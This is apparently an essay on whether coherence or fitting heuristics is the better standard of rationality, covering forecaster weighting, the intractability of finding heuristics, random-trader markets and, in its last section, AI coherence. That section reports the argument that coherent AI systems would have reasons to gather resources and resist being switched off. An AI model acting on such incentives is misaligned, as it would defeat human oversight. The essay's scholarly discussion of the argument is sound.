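Her first two answers add up to 110%, but her third is only 80%. The researchers replace her answers with the closest set that adds up. This lowers her average error from 30 to about 27 percentage points, because it makes her answer about Armstrong worse but improves the other two by more in total. The distance between her original and corrected answers measures her incoherence. The researchers then average everyone's corrected answers, giving more weight to people who needed less correction.

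In the best case, weighting people by coherence reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting them equally. The researchers had already corrected everyone's answers, so this gain came entirely from the weighting. It was largest when about 60 other questions separated the related statements. A student who knows the answer will respond coherently without trying, while one who is guessing will probably forget what she said before. When the related statements came one after another, a student could make her guesses add up, so coherence was a weaker sign of what she knew.

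This may explain why consistency did not predict accuracy among the economists. They answered related questions in one survey, and many would have known Bayes' rule, so they could be coherent without knowing anything about prostate cancer. The moon-landing example also shows that coherence can be a useful clue to accuracy without causing it, since teaching a student to make her guesses add up would not teach her who landed on the moon.

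In other tasks, coherent reasoning does produce accurate answers. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people received some probabilities about two species of turtle and had to work out the others. Bayes' rule gave the exact answers, so anyone who reasoned incoherently from the figures got the wrong answer. Giving coherent people more weight again made the group's average more accurate, although extreme weights sometimes made it less accurate than milder ones did.

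Similar methods have worked outside the laboratory. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people, and improved on weighting them equally. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave coherence tests to superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

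These results count against the suggestion by Arkes and colleagues that coherence and accuracy may be unrelated in many domains. But the link often holds only within a topic. In the students' experiment, coherence on the other 59 topics only weakly predicted accuracy on the remaining one, and it was almost useless as a predictor when related statements appeared together. So an employer could not safely use a general coherence test to find people who know about prostate cancer.

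### An experiment on the costs

None of this evidence isolates the effect of becoming more coherent. The arbitrage experiments come closest, but their traders created the losses. Evidence that people do badly in general would not isolate it either. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, argues that people often fail to reach their own goals, and that defenders of ecological rationality have not supported their most optimistic claims. This fairly challenges that optimism, but many of these failures, such as overrating one's own abilities, are mistakes about the world rather than conflicts between choices.

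A decisive experiment would change people's coherence without changing their other circumstances. Researchers could recruit people who regularly choose loans or insurance and first ask them what they want from these choices. A computer program would show a randomly chosen half where their choices conflict and ask them to resolve the conflict, without recommending an option. The other half would spend the same amount of time reviewing their choices, but the program wouldn't show them the conflicts. The researchers would follow both groups for several years and compare how much they paid and how well they met their goals.

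If the first group became more coherent and did better, incoherence had been hurting their results. If they did no better despite becoming more coherent, the warnings about lost money would look exaggerated, at least for loans and insurance. Another group could learn a simple rule suited to the decision, such as comparing loans by their total cost. Comparing the groups would show whether a person with an hour to spare gains more from removing her contradictions or from learning a good heuristic.

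The experiment would have to be large. With 517 households, Choi and colleagues could only just distinguish an 18% difference in wealth from chance. To detect an effect half that size equally well, researchers would need about four times as many households, or roughly 2,000, and more if the program made people only slightly more coherent.

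## Whether choosing the right heuristic is easier than being coherent

A person may be able to remove the contradictions from a few decisions about loans in an hour, but nobody has time to make all their beliefs and choices consistent. Arkes and colleagues count this against coherence as a general standard. The same argument can also be made against ecological rationality, which they defend, because finding the heuristics that suit each environment may be just as hard.

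### Why coherence is hard to compute

The 4,498,500 pairs that Arkes and colleagues count among 3,000 beliefs are not the real obstacle. They write that the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of beliefs n, but it grows only with the square:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2.

Doubling the number of beliefs roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but the number of combinations of true and false grows exponentially, to 2ⁿ for n beliefs. At one pair a second, a person with 60 beliefs could check all 1,770 pairs in half an hour. Checking every combination would take her about 37 million years, even at a thousand a second.

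A problem can have a huge number of combinations and still be easy. There are more than 10^124 ways to order 83 cities, yet a few hundred comparisons are enough to sort them by population. But nobody has found a similar shortcut for testing whether a large set of beliefs can all be true at once, which is an NP-hard problem.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that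 Wears the Crown* (2026) describes several, including finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another and colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Either all of these have quick methods or none does. Most computer scientists believe none does, though nobody has proved it, and the hardness results in this debate rely on that belief.

Probabilities raise a similar difficulty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events depend directly on which, with a table of probabilities for each event. Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof, which Arkes and colleagues cite, is about inference in such a network, for example working out how likely a disease is given a dozen symptoms, and not about checking the network for consistency. The network needs no such check, because any properly completed set of tables describes one coherent set of probabilities. Paul Dagum and Michael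 Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard.

Being coherent doesn't require checking for coherence. Someone who ranks houses by giving each a single score has transitive preferences, however many houses there are, and she never has to check them pair by pair. Her difficulty is finding scores that reflect everything she cares about.

### Putting the cues in order

Gigerenzer's group has judged other people's theories by whether they are tractable. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2008 article in which Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Daniel Goldstein require that people be able to carry out a model's computations in the real world, not just in an experiment with a few cues. Gigerenzer and his coauthors thought this requirement ruled out NP-hard models such as inference in Bayesian networks.

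Take-the-best is easily tractable once a person has ordered her cues by validity. But Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected in 2002 that working out this order takes a lot of computation. Calculating the validity of nine cues for 83 German cities means checking each cue on all 3,403 pairs of cities, or 30,627 comparisons. At one comparison a second, this would take about eight and a half hours, which is tedious but not intractable.

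The order of validity is not always the best order, though. In this made-up example, a person wants to judge which of two cities is larger:

| City, largest first | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |

Cue 1 is right in all four pairs where it differs, cue 3 in two of four, and cue 2 in one of three. Take-the-best therefore checks cue 1, then cue 3, then cue 2, and wrongly picks D over C. Checking the cues in the order 1, 2, 3 would give the right answer for every pair.

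Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the cue order with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. They also showed that no quick method can guarantee, for every set of data, an order that makes at most a hundred times as many mistakes as the best one. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. The number of examples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of cues, but she has no quick way to use them. The approximation result depends on the details of the task, however. *Randomized Algorithms* considers a related problem in which finding the best order is still NP-hard but the approximation result holds only in part.

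Schmitt and Martignon also show that a greedy method, like the one Gigerenzer and Brighton tested, always finds an error-free order if one exists. In the example, it would put cue 2 second. But the greedy version did worse than take-the-best on new German cities, so an order that fits the known cases better may not help with new ones. Nine cues also have only 362,880 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. The difficulty of ordering cues is therefore a weak objection to take-the-best as people have tested it, but a more serious one when someone has dozens of cues to choose from.

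### Finding a whole set of heuristics

A person also needs to know when to use take-the-best and when to count cues, copy somebody else or use another heuristic. Gigerenzer's group calls a person's collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that finding a good toolbox is intractable, and Rich and colleagues extended the proof.

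Their model of an environment lists the situations an agent may meet, the events present in each and the actions that would be satisfactory there. A heuristic is a short list of cues, each paired with an action. The agent takes the action paired with the first cue that holds, or a default action if none does. Another list of the same kind selects which heuristic to use. The ecological rationality of the toolbox is

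er = situations in which it picks a satisfactory action / all situations.

The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose ecological rationality meets some minimum level. For 40 events and 10 actions, Rich and colleagues count about 10^86 possible toolboxes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. They point out that this large number doesn't by itself prove that the search is hard.

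The proof translates a known hard problem into this one. Suppose six villages stand in a ring around a lake and the district can afford two fire engines. Every village must have an engine or be next to a village that has one. Placing the engines in villages 1 and 4 covers all six. With many villages and an irregular network of roads, deciding where to place the engines is NP-hard.

Suppose an animal has to decide when to flee. It faces six dangers and can learn to watch for six warning signs, arranged in a ring. Each danger comes with the sign of the same number and that sign's two neighbours, so danger 1 comes with signs 6, 1 and 2. When there are no signs, the animal should stay where it is. If it can watch for only two signs, watching for 1 and 4 will always lead it to the right decision, for the same reason that fire engines in villages 1 and 4 protect everyone. Anyone with a quick general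 method for finding such rules could therefore use it to place fire engines. The difficulty comes from limiting the number of signs, since an animal that could watch for all six would flee at any of them.

Rich and colleagues prove that the search remains hard even if a good toolbox is known to exist, and even if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. Suppose a new danger appears that comes with sign 2 alone. The animal must now give up both its old signs and watch for 2 and 5, because keeping sign 4 alongside sign 2 would miss danger 6, and keeping sign 1 would miss dangers 4 and 5. If it changed one sign at a time and kept only the changes that reduced its mistakes, it would never reach this pair. Here it would be left with a single mistake, but in other environments a process of small improvements can get stuck far below any minimum standard one might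 set.

They also prove that the problem stays hard however low the required success rate is, but this result is less striking than it sounds. If there are two actions and one of them is right in each situation, an agent can succeed at least half the time by always taking whichever is right more often. A target of 10% can be hard to reach only if there are more than ten actions, or if some situations have no satisfactory action.

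### Leaving the search to others

In *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) begin their answer to the charge of hidden computation by pointing out that people can rely on the experience of others. Evolution, culture and other people can all supply a cue order, so a young doctor, for instance, doesn't have to discover for herself which symptom to check first.

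That answer is fair for the doctor, but it doesn't explain how anyone found the order. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this answer only moves the hard work from the individual to her ancestors. They prove that it is NP-hard to evolve an adaptive toolbox, a mind made up of many specialised modules, or a resource-rational mind, which balances the quality of its decisions against the resources that thinking uses. The result also holds for random mutation, given another assumption that most computer scientists accept. By contrast, a classical utility maximiser is easy to evolve because it needs only a short program that goes through every action and every possible situation and picks the best action. This does little to support the classical view, since the program would take too long to run for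 an animal to use it.

These proofs concern a process that has to work in every possible environment, whereas evolution had to work only in the actual one. People do have some good heuristics, such as the one for catching a ball, so perhaps the search for them succeeded by luck. Rich and colleagues reply that luck is a poor explanation, just as it would be for a coin that landed tails 100 times in a row. They add that successes are easy to find because researchers choose tasks in which heuristics do well. Their reply is convincing as an objection to luck, but something about the real world presumably made the search easier, and defenders of the toolbox have yet to identify it.

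Inheritance and imitation help less in a new environment. The first buyers of a new kind of investment can't copy anyone with a long record of success in it. They can copy people who did well with older investments, but then they have to judge whether the new one is similar enough, so they again face the problem of choosing a heuristic.

### Rough cue orders

The second reply from Katsikopoulos and colleagues is stronger. They tested take-the-best on 19 of the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest after training it on very few objects. When it used the cues' original numbers instead of yes/no values, it was right in 74% of new pairs after training on seven objects, and in 76% after training on half of all the objects. Seven cities form 21 pairs, so ordering nine cues takes at most 189 comparisons instead of 30,627.

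Other methods did worse with so little data. Regression on the same numbers needed nine objects to overtake tallying. With five to ten objects, take-the-best was at least five percentage points ahead of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method that treats the cues as unrelated. The comparison with naive Bayes is a little unfair, because that method used only yes/no cues.

The orders learned from such small samples were mostly wrong. With two to eight objects, the three most valid cues were all more likely than not to be out of place. This hardly mattered, since the correlation between correct order and accuracy never exceeded 0.2. Knowing the direction of each cue, such as whether more unemployment goes with more or less homelessness, mattered much more. With two objects, the correlation between correct directions and accuracy was between 0.6 and 0.7. Order still made some difference, since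 Minimalist, which takes the cues in random order, predicted worse.

People often know the directions of cues without any data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked participants about 51 cues in ten of the environments. In most of these environments, take-the-best based on participants' intuitions did about as well as expected had it learned the cue order from half the objects.

This is good news for someone entering a new environment, as long as she gets some early feedback and the environment then stays the same. No cue changed direction in the simulations. A person who has relied for years on a cue that now points the other way will do worse than chance when she uses it to decide, and she can't tell from a rough order of cues that it has changed. Intuitions can also be wrong from the start. In a 1969 study by Loren and Jean Chapman, students saw a positive correlation between homosexuality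 and certain readings of ink blots even though the correlation in the material was negative.

The success of rough cue orders also supports defenders of coherence norms, because a person who can settle for a good enough cue order can also settle for coherent enough beliefs. The theorems don't favor either side, because finding an approximate answer can be as hard as finding an exact one for both cue orders and Bayesian networks.

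### Environments that make the search easy

Defenders of heuristics can also say that people never meet the difficult environments on which the proofs depend. Some restrictions on the environment do make the problem easier. Schmitt and Martignon show that one can find the best cue order very quickly if no object lacks more than one cue and the comparisons don't contradict one another. If only the first condition holds, the problem is NP-hard again.

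Rich and colleagues accept this kind of reply in principle, but want its defenders to name the restrictions. They warn that the conditions that make a heuristic work differ from those that let an agent find it. If famous tennis players usually win, betting on the famous one is a good rule, but this doesn't explain how anyone came to use fame as a cue. A spectator could notice that link after watching a few matches, so the example supports their point less well than cases where success depends on a combination of cues, such as the animal's two warning signs.

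Bayesians can also assume environments that make inference easy. Inference in a Bayesian network is quick if there is never more than one path between two events. Van Rooij and Wright argue that one can't explain how people solve an intractable problem just by saying that they use heuristics, and recommend revising the description of the problem instead. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examine five readings of the Bayesian defense that people merely behave as if they had calculated the rational answer, and conclude that none avoids intractability.

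In a changing environment, the agent would also have to notice when the helpful restriction no longer holds. For example, a person who uses one cue because it has always been enough needs a way to tell when it no longer is. The proofs about small changes suggest that repairing her rule may then be much harder than noticing the fault.

### What people can be required to do

Many philosophers hold that people are obliged to do only what they can do. If so, nobody has a duty to be perfectly coherent, because nobody can be, and a contradiction somewhere among a person's thousands of beliefs doesn't make her irrational. Coherence could still be the right standard, though. In most chess positions no one can compute the best move, but some moves are still better than others, and a player who overlooks an immediate checkmate has made a mistake.

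Most of the contradictions that psychologists study are this obvious. One comparison is enough to see that Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and three are enough to find the cycle in Mr S.'s preferences. Intractability doesn't excuse these contradictions. It is still a reason not to advise people to make all their beliefs coherent before they act, because checking takes time that they could spend gathering evidence, and removing one contradiction can create another.

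The same reasoning applies to ecological rationality. Nobody can be required to have the best possible toolbox, but a person who sees that her rule keeps failing has a reason to change it. Rich and colleagues conclude only that ecological rationality lacks the tractability advantage it seemed to have, not that it is the wrong norm.

For a single familiar task, choosing a heuristic is still much easier than building a full Bayesian model, as the results with seven objects suggest. Nobody has shown that this is true of choosing a whole repertoire of heuristics for a changing world. On a single task, a person can often meet both standards. If she keeps to one rough cue order and has a yes or no for every cue, her choices by take-the-best are transitive, apart from guesses, without her checking any pair for consistency.

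## Whether markets and institutions can supply the consistency that individuals lack

Markets may supply some of the consistency that individuals lack. In laboratory experiments, people learned to stop reversing their preferences when traders exploited the reversals through arbitrage. Some economists go further and argue that a market can produce orderly results even if its participants learn nothing and choose at random.

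### Random shoppers

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a limited budget is enough to explain why people buy less of something when its price rises, without economists' usual assumption that people maximise utility. When onions become more expensive, a shopper can afford fewer of them, so on average she will buy fewer even if she fills her basket at random.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. Suppose a shopper with income I spends a random share α of it on a good with price p. She buys

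x = αI / p.

Her average purchase is the average share times I / p, which falls as p rises. Becker assumed that every share was equally likely, but Peck's proof works for any distribution of shares. The averages also match the purchases of someone who maximises a utility function that leads her to spend a fixed share of her income on each good, so an economist who saw only the averages could not tell the two consumers apart.

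The difference appears in individual baskets. Suppose shoppers each have $10 a month and split it at random between rice and beans each month, with every split equally likely. At the earlier prices for rice ($2 a kilo in January, $1 in February) and beans ($1, then $2), they buy an average of 2.5 kilos of rice in January and 5 in February, as a sensible consumer might. But a quarter of them buy less rice in February, when it is cheaper. One in nine contradicts herself as the earlier shopper did, spending at least two-thirds of her money on rice in January and at most a third in February.

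Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Tubaro, 2009, *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*). *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues, in a conclusion Becker would have disliked, that institutions explain the demand curve and theories of choice add nothing, because budgets and bankruptcy are features of how a society organises its economy. But if so, economists can't infer from what people buy what makes them better off. Shoppers choosing at random would still produce a tidy demand curve, even though many of them would buy food they don't much like.

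Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in the same year. Becker's shoppers respond to prices that somebody else has set. According to Econlib's summary of Kirzner's objection, a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone takes prices as given, so at least some people must be acting purposefully.

### Random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders set the prices too. The traders used a double auction, the format of many stock exchanges. Buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like, and a sale takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price.

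Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The students wanted to test their trading programs against their teacher's, so Shyam Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. They ran twelve copies of it, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each buyer had a fixed value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a fixed cost for every unit it could sell. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. The programs had no memory and did not learn. In another version, Gode and Sunder removed the limits, so traders could bid or ask anything up to $200 and often traded at a loss.

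They measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total they could have made. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports the averages:

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, free to trade at a loss | 78.3% |
| Random, barred from trading at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

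Barring traders from trading at a loss is not enough to produce such efficiency. In an example from Tubaro, five buyers value a good at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers have costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1.

| Who trades with whom (value, cost) | Total profit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1, 8 and 3, 6 and 5 | $15 | 100% |
| 10 and 9, 8 and 7, 6 and 5, 4 and 3, 2 and 1 | $5 | 33% |

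Nobody loses money in either case. The auction makes the first arrangement more likely because the highest bid and the lowest asking price always come first. A buyer with a high value draws its bids from a wider range, so it tends to bid higher and trade earlier.

A simpler auction shows how much this priority rule can achieve by itself. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit, one buyer values it at $1, and a huge crowd of others value it at v, which is less than $1. All of them bid at random up to their values, and the highest bid wins. With so many rivals, someone will bid almost v, so the first buyer loses whenever its own bid is below v. That happens with probability v and wastes 1 − v, so the expected loss is

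v(1 − v),

which is never more than 25 cents. If rivals value the unit highly, they often win but little is lost, and if they value it at almost nothing, they rarely win. Efficiency is therefore at least 75%, the figure Sunder gives. It rises to at least 81% when sellers name random prices as well and the auction collects all offers before matching them. If someone simply handed the unit to a person at random, efficiency could fall almost to zero.

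How well human traders do also depends on the market's rules. In 1948, Edward Chamberlin let people meet at random and haggle. Prices varied widely, and buyers and sellers missed many of the possible gains from trade. In 1962, Vernon Smith made all bids, asking prices and sales public, and prices soon settled close to the level where supply equals demand.

Sunder also describes work with Karim Jamal on markets where the traders were programs that had to judge uncertain prospects. In some markets the programs used Bayes' rule, and in others they used shortcuts that psychologists consider biased. Both kinds of market converged on the prices that theory predicts for profit-maximising Bayesians. Economists can therefore be right about prices even if individuals are as biased as psychologists say.

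### Ecological rationality without a decider

Smith received a Nobel Prize for such experiments and called the Nobel lecture of 2002 "Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics".

 

After finishing the lecture, Smith found that Gigerenzer's group had already applied the term "ecological rationality" to individuals. Smith instead looks for intelligence in the environment, in rules and norms that may work well even though the people who follow them could not explain why. In the lecture, Smith said markets economise on "information, understanding, rationality, numbers of agents, and virtue".

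The two uses of "ecological rationality" lead to different research. Someone following Gigerenzer might hold the auction fixed and ask which bidding rule earns most, while someone following Smith might compare auctions using the same bidding behavior in each, even if that behavior is random.

The political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn and the philosopher Andy Clark have drawn the related conclusion that theories of rational choice work best where competition constrains choice. A firm that ignores its costs will go bankrupt, but a shopper who buys the wrong jam can keep buying it. On this view, when the theory predicts a firm's behaviour well, this is largely because of competition, so the prediction is poor evidence about how the firm's managers think.

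### How numbers reach a court

The way institutions present information can also help. In a study of DNA evidence by Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, only 13% of the legal professionals judged the evidence correctly when given conditional probabilities, compared with 68% when given natural frequencies, which are simple counts of cases. The group was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

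Suppose a million men could have left a sample at a crime scene, and one innocent man in 100,000 would match it by chance. A lawyer can say that an innocent man has a 0.001% probability of matching, which sounds like proof of guilt. Or she can say that about ten innocent men would match, along with the man who left the sample. So without other evidence, a man who matches has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the source.

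The count spares the judge most of the calculation in Bayes' rule, so it helps her meet the norm rather than replacing it. Whether she gets that help also depends on who chooses the format. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, give the example of leaflets saying that screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25%, where a count would show a reduction from 4 in 1,000 women to 3.

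### What the traders bring with them

Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as discipline imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop a rich buyer from paying $90 for something worth $50 to her, because only she knows how much she values it. To enforce the ban, the organisers would have to ask buyers how much they value the goods and confiscate any spare cash. An outside check is easier to apply when the test is public, as with the proof checkers that some AI systems use.

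Gjerstad and Shachat are right about this, so the rise from 78.3% to 98.7% measures something the traders contribute. Tubaro agrees but stresses how little it is, since the traders refuse to make themselves worse off but don't try to do as well as possible. They also had to buy their most valuable unit first, as a person short of water drinks before she fills her pond. Tubaro counts this as further good sense, and the rules of a double auction don't themselves require it.

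Refusing losses would not protect someone with circular preferences. Mr S. considers each of the dean's trades an improvement, so he could refuse every trade he saw as a loss and still end up $3 poorer. Gode and Sunder's traders could not lose money this way because, although their bids were random, the experimenters gave them one kind of good and a fixed value for each unit. The experiment therefore shows that a market can work without clever bidding, but not that it can cope with people whose own preferences conflict.

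### Where random traders fail

Even in simple markets, random traders resemble people more in efficiency than in prices. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, prices within a trading period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Random traders' prices tend to settle during a period because the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least trade first, which leaves a narrower range of possible prices. But prices spread out again at the start of the next period because random traders carry over no information from the last one. A program that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept produced a standard deviation of 1.74, close to the human figure.

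Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average prices can also be wrong when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose there are plenty of sellers, all with costs of $50. Competition should bring the price down to about $50, but random sellers ask for anything between $50 and $200, so nearly every sale is above $50. Cliff and Bruten's own traders adjusted their profit margins in response to recent offers and came much closer to human results.

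Duffy describes two harder markets. In one, by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox, sellers paid a large cost only if they chose to trade, so each had to guess how many others would enter. People did worse than in ordinary double auctions, and random traders did much worse than people. In the other, by Paul Brewer and colleagues, the experimenters replaced every unit as soon as someone traded it, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. People still found a stable price, but random traders' prices showed no tendency to settle. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* makes a smaller change, removing traders' freedom to keep drawing new random offers. Refusing losses then no longer ensures high efficiency, and learning helps a great deal.

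Traders in a double auction can also misprice assets badly. In experiments published by Smith and colleagues in 1988, participants traded an asset that paid a dividend each period. An asset that pays an average of 10 cents in each of ten periods and then expires worthless is worth $1 in the first period and 10 cents in the last. Inexperienced traders typically paid too little at first, then bid the price far above the asset's value before it crashed. John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced this pattern with nearly random programs that based their offers partly on the previous period's average price. The double auction makes up for careless bidding on ordinary goods, but it did not stop these traders from copying one another's mistakes.

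Markets also work less reliably when conditions keep changing. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) ran double auctions in which supply and demand varied randomly between periods. Efficiency was higher, and prices came closer to their predicted level, when there was more to gain from trading. So the auction rules alone do not guarantee efficiency or the predicted prices.

### Consistent outcomes and consistent agents

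Individual coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent results in a group. Disorderly people can produce an orderly total, as Becker's shoppers do. Conversely, three voters with transitive preferences can produce circular majorities, just as three criteria can give one person circular preferences. Tubaro mentions a more general result in economics, the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which implies that rational consumers need not add up to a well-behaved market.

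This supports Sunder against anyone who infers from orderly markets that people are rational. But it gives an individual little reason to stop caring about her own consistency, because efficiency measures total profit regardless of who gets it. A seller who accepts $35 for a unit when others are getting $80 may not reduce the total, but she has lost $45. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, notes that people's profits tended weakly to move closer to predicted profits from day to day, while random traders' profits did not. People were learning to look after their own interests, which the efficiency figures hardly reflect.

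The same distinction applies to choices outside markets. According to Todd and Gigerenzer, 28% of Americans are potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. Most American states count people as donors only if they sign up, whereas France counts them unless they opt out, and most people in both countries stay with the default. The default makes each country's result predictable, but someone who would be a donor in Paris and not in Chicago only because of the default has shown no settled view about donating her organs.

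### Surroundings that someone else designs

Whoever writes the rules can then change the result without changing anybody's mind. In experiments with people, price ceilings pushed prices down even when the ceiling was above the normal price, where it should make no difference because nobody needs to trade above it. Gode and Sunder later found the same with random traders. If sellers can ask for at most $120 instead of $200, their random demands are lower on average. Ladley adds that a ceiling has no effect on prices if it is introduced after human traders have settled on one. Human traders can then rely on what they have learned, which random traders can't do.

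An institution can also increase the total gains from trade without making the people who trade in it better off. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, replaced some human traders with programs that reacted faster to news. Programs that posted offers and waited for takers increased the total gains, but the increase went to the programs, so the remaining human traders were no better off.

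Gigerenzer has complained that talk of people's biases can distract from the institutions that harm them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research department published an article that suggested 17 cognitive biases as causes. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion for illegal conduct and irresponsible lending, which an account of the crisis based only on borrowers' reasoning would have missed.

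The sociologist Steve Fuller (2000), in *Against an uncritical sense of adaptiveness*, objects that ecological rationality has no place for a "meta-rationality" that questions the environment, so it could justify all sorts of conformity as rational. For example, an official who survives under a corrupt government by copying her colleagues is using a heuristic that fits her surroundings very well.

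Gigerenzer's group does criticise environments, for example medical leaflets that leave patients confused. But the aim of informing patients doesn't come from the fit between a heuristic and a leaflet. Fuller is therefore right that fit alone gives no grounds for criticism, though the group can appeal to the goal its method starts with. Coherence norms don't provide those grounds either, since the official may be perfectly coherent. They can at most show her that her conduct conflicts with other things she cares about.

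People who change their own surroundings need consistent preferences as well as habits that fit those surroundings. A woman who wants to save can have part of each month's pay go into a locked account, after which she needs little self-control. The account can help her stick to a plan but not choose one. Suppose she prefers the locked account to her current account, shares to the locked account, and her current account to shares. She will keep moving her money, and if the bank charges for each move, it can use her as a money pump, charging her repeatedly to end up where she started.

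To avoid this, she needs preferences that don't run in a circle, but they can be incomplete. She could also leave the choice to an adviser or a law, but then the adviser or the legislators need a stable aim, and she needs some reason to trust it. The remaining possibility is that nobody chose the arrangement. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the societies that used them to survive. A rule with that history can serve people well, but they still have to judge whether it gives them what they want.

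## Whether capable AI systems are coherent, and whether they need to be

People increasingly let AI systems shop, invest and write software for them. A system with circular preferences could lose its owner's money, just as a person with such preferences could lose their own, by paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. Some AI researchers argue that capable systems won't stay incoherent for long, because incoherence wastes resources.

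### The argument from waste

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems will tend to become coherent, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has since developed the argument. Suppose an AI system that manages a company's files prefers server B to server A, server C to server B, and server A to server C. It will keep moving the files in a circle, using electricity each time and achieving nothing. Its developers have a reason to fix the fault, rival systems without it will do better, and a system that can rewrite its own code may fix it itself. If the same happens to every other kind of incoherence, the system will end up acting as if it maximised expected utility. Many who accept this argument are worried, because a system that maximises almost any fixed quantity has a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off.

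The argument inherits the gaps in the money-pump arguments, which don't clearly rule out incomplete preferences and include no true pump for continuity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour pursues a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply pursuing a goal. A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly if its utility function gives 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else, and the file system is also coherent if its utility function rewards moving files.

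This is the problem of free redescription again. The argument yields no predictions until somebody specifies what the system's preferences are about. A theorem can't supply that, but training might. Developers often reward a system for results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and a system that ran in circles would score badly. Grace (2021) answers Shah along these lines in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that pressure towards coherence still changes how systems behave. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise treats goal-directed behaviour as something coherence may encourage but doesn't logically require.

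The pressure to be coherent could be weak, though. Companies compete, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular choices even when every director is consistent. Presumably few people exploit those choices, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. An AI system with circular preferences would lose money through them only if somebody knew what they were, wanted to exploit them and could offer the right trades. That person could often cheat even a perfectly coherent system by feeding it false information. Developers might therefore protect a trading system better by teaching it more about markets than by removing the last inconsistencies in its preferences.

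We also can't rely on an incoherent system to make itself coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original system's preferences. Any other way of breaking the cycle would also conflict with at least one of the original's preferences.

The arguments support only the modest claim that training pushes AI systems towards coherence where incoherence lowers their performance. How far it has pushed them has to be measured.

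### Five properties called coherence

Researchers have measured at least five different things under this name, mostly in language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text.

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Transitive stated preferences | The model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Agreement between statement and action | It says it prefers an outcome but does nothing to bring it about |
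| Stable answers to reworded questions | It changes its answer when two options swap places |
| Consistent probabilities | It gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain |
| Low random error | It gets the same problem wrong in a different way each time |

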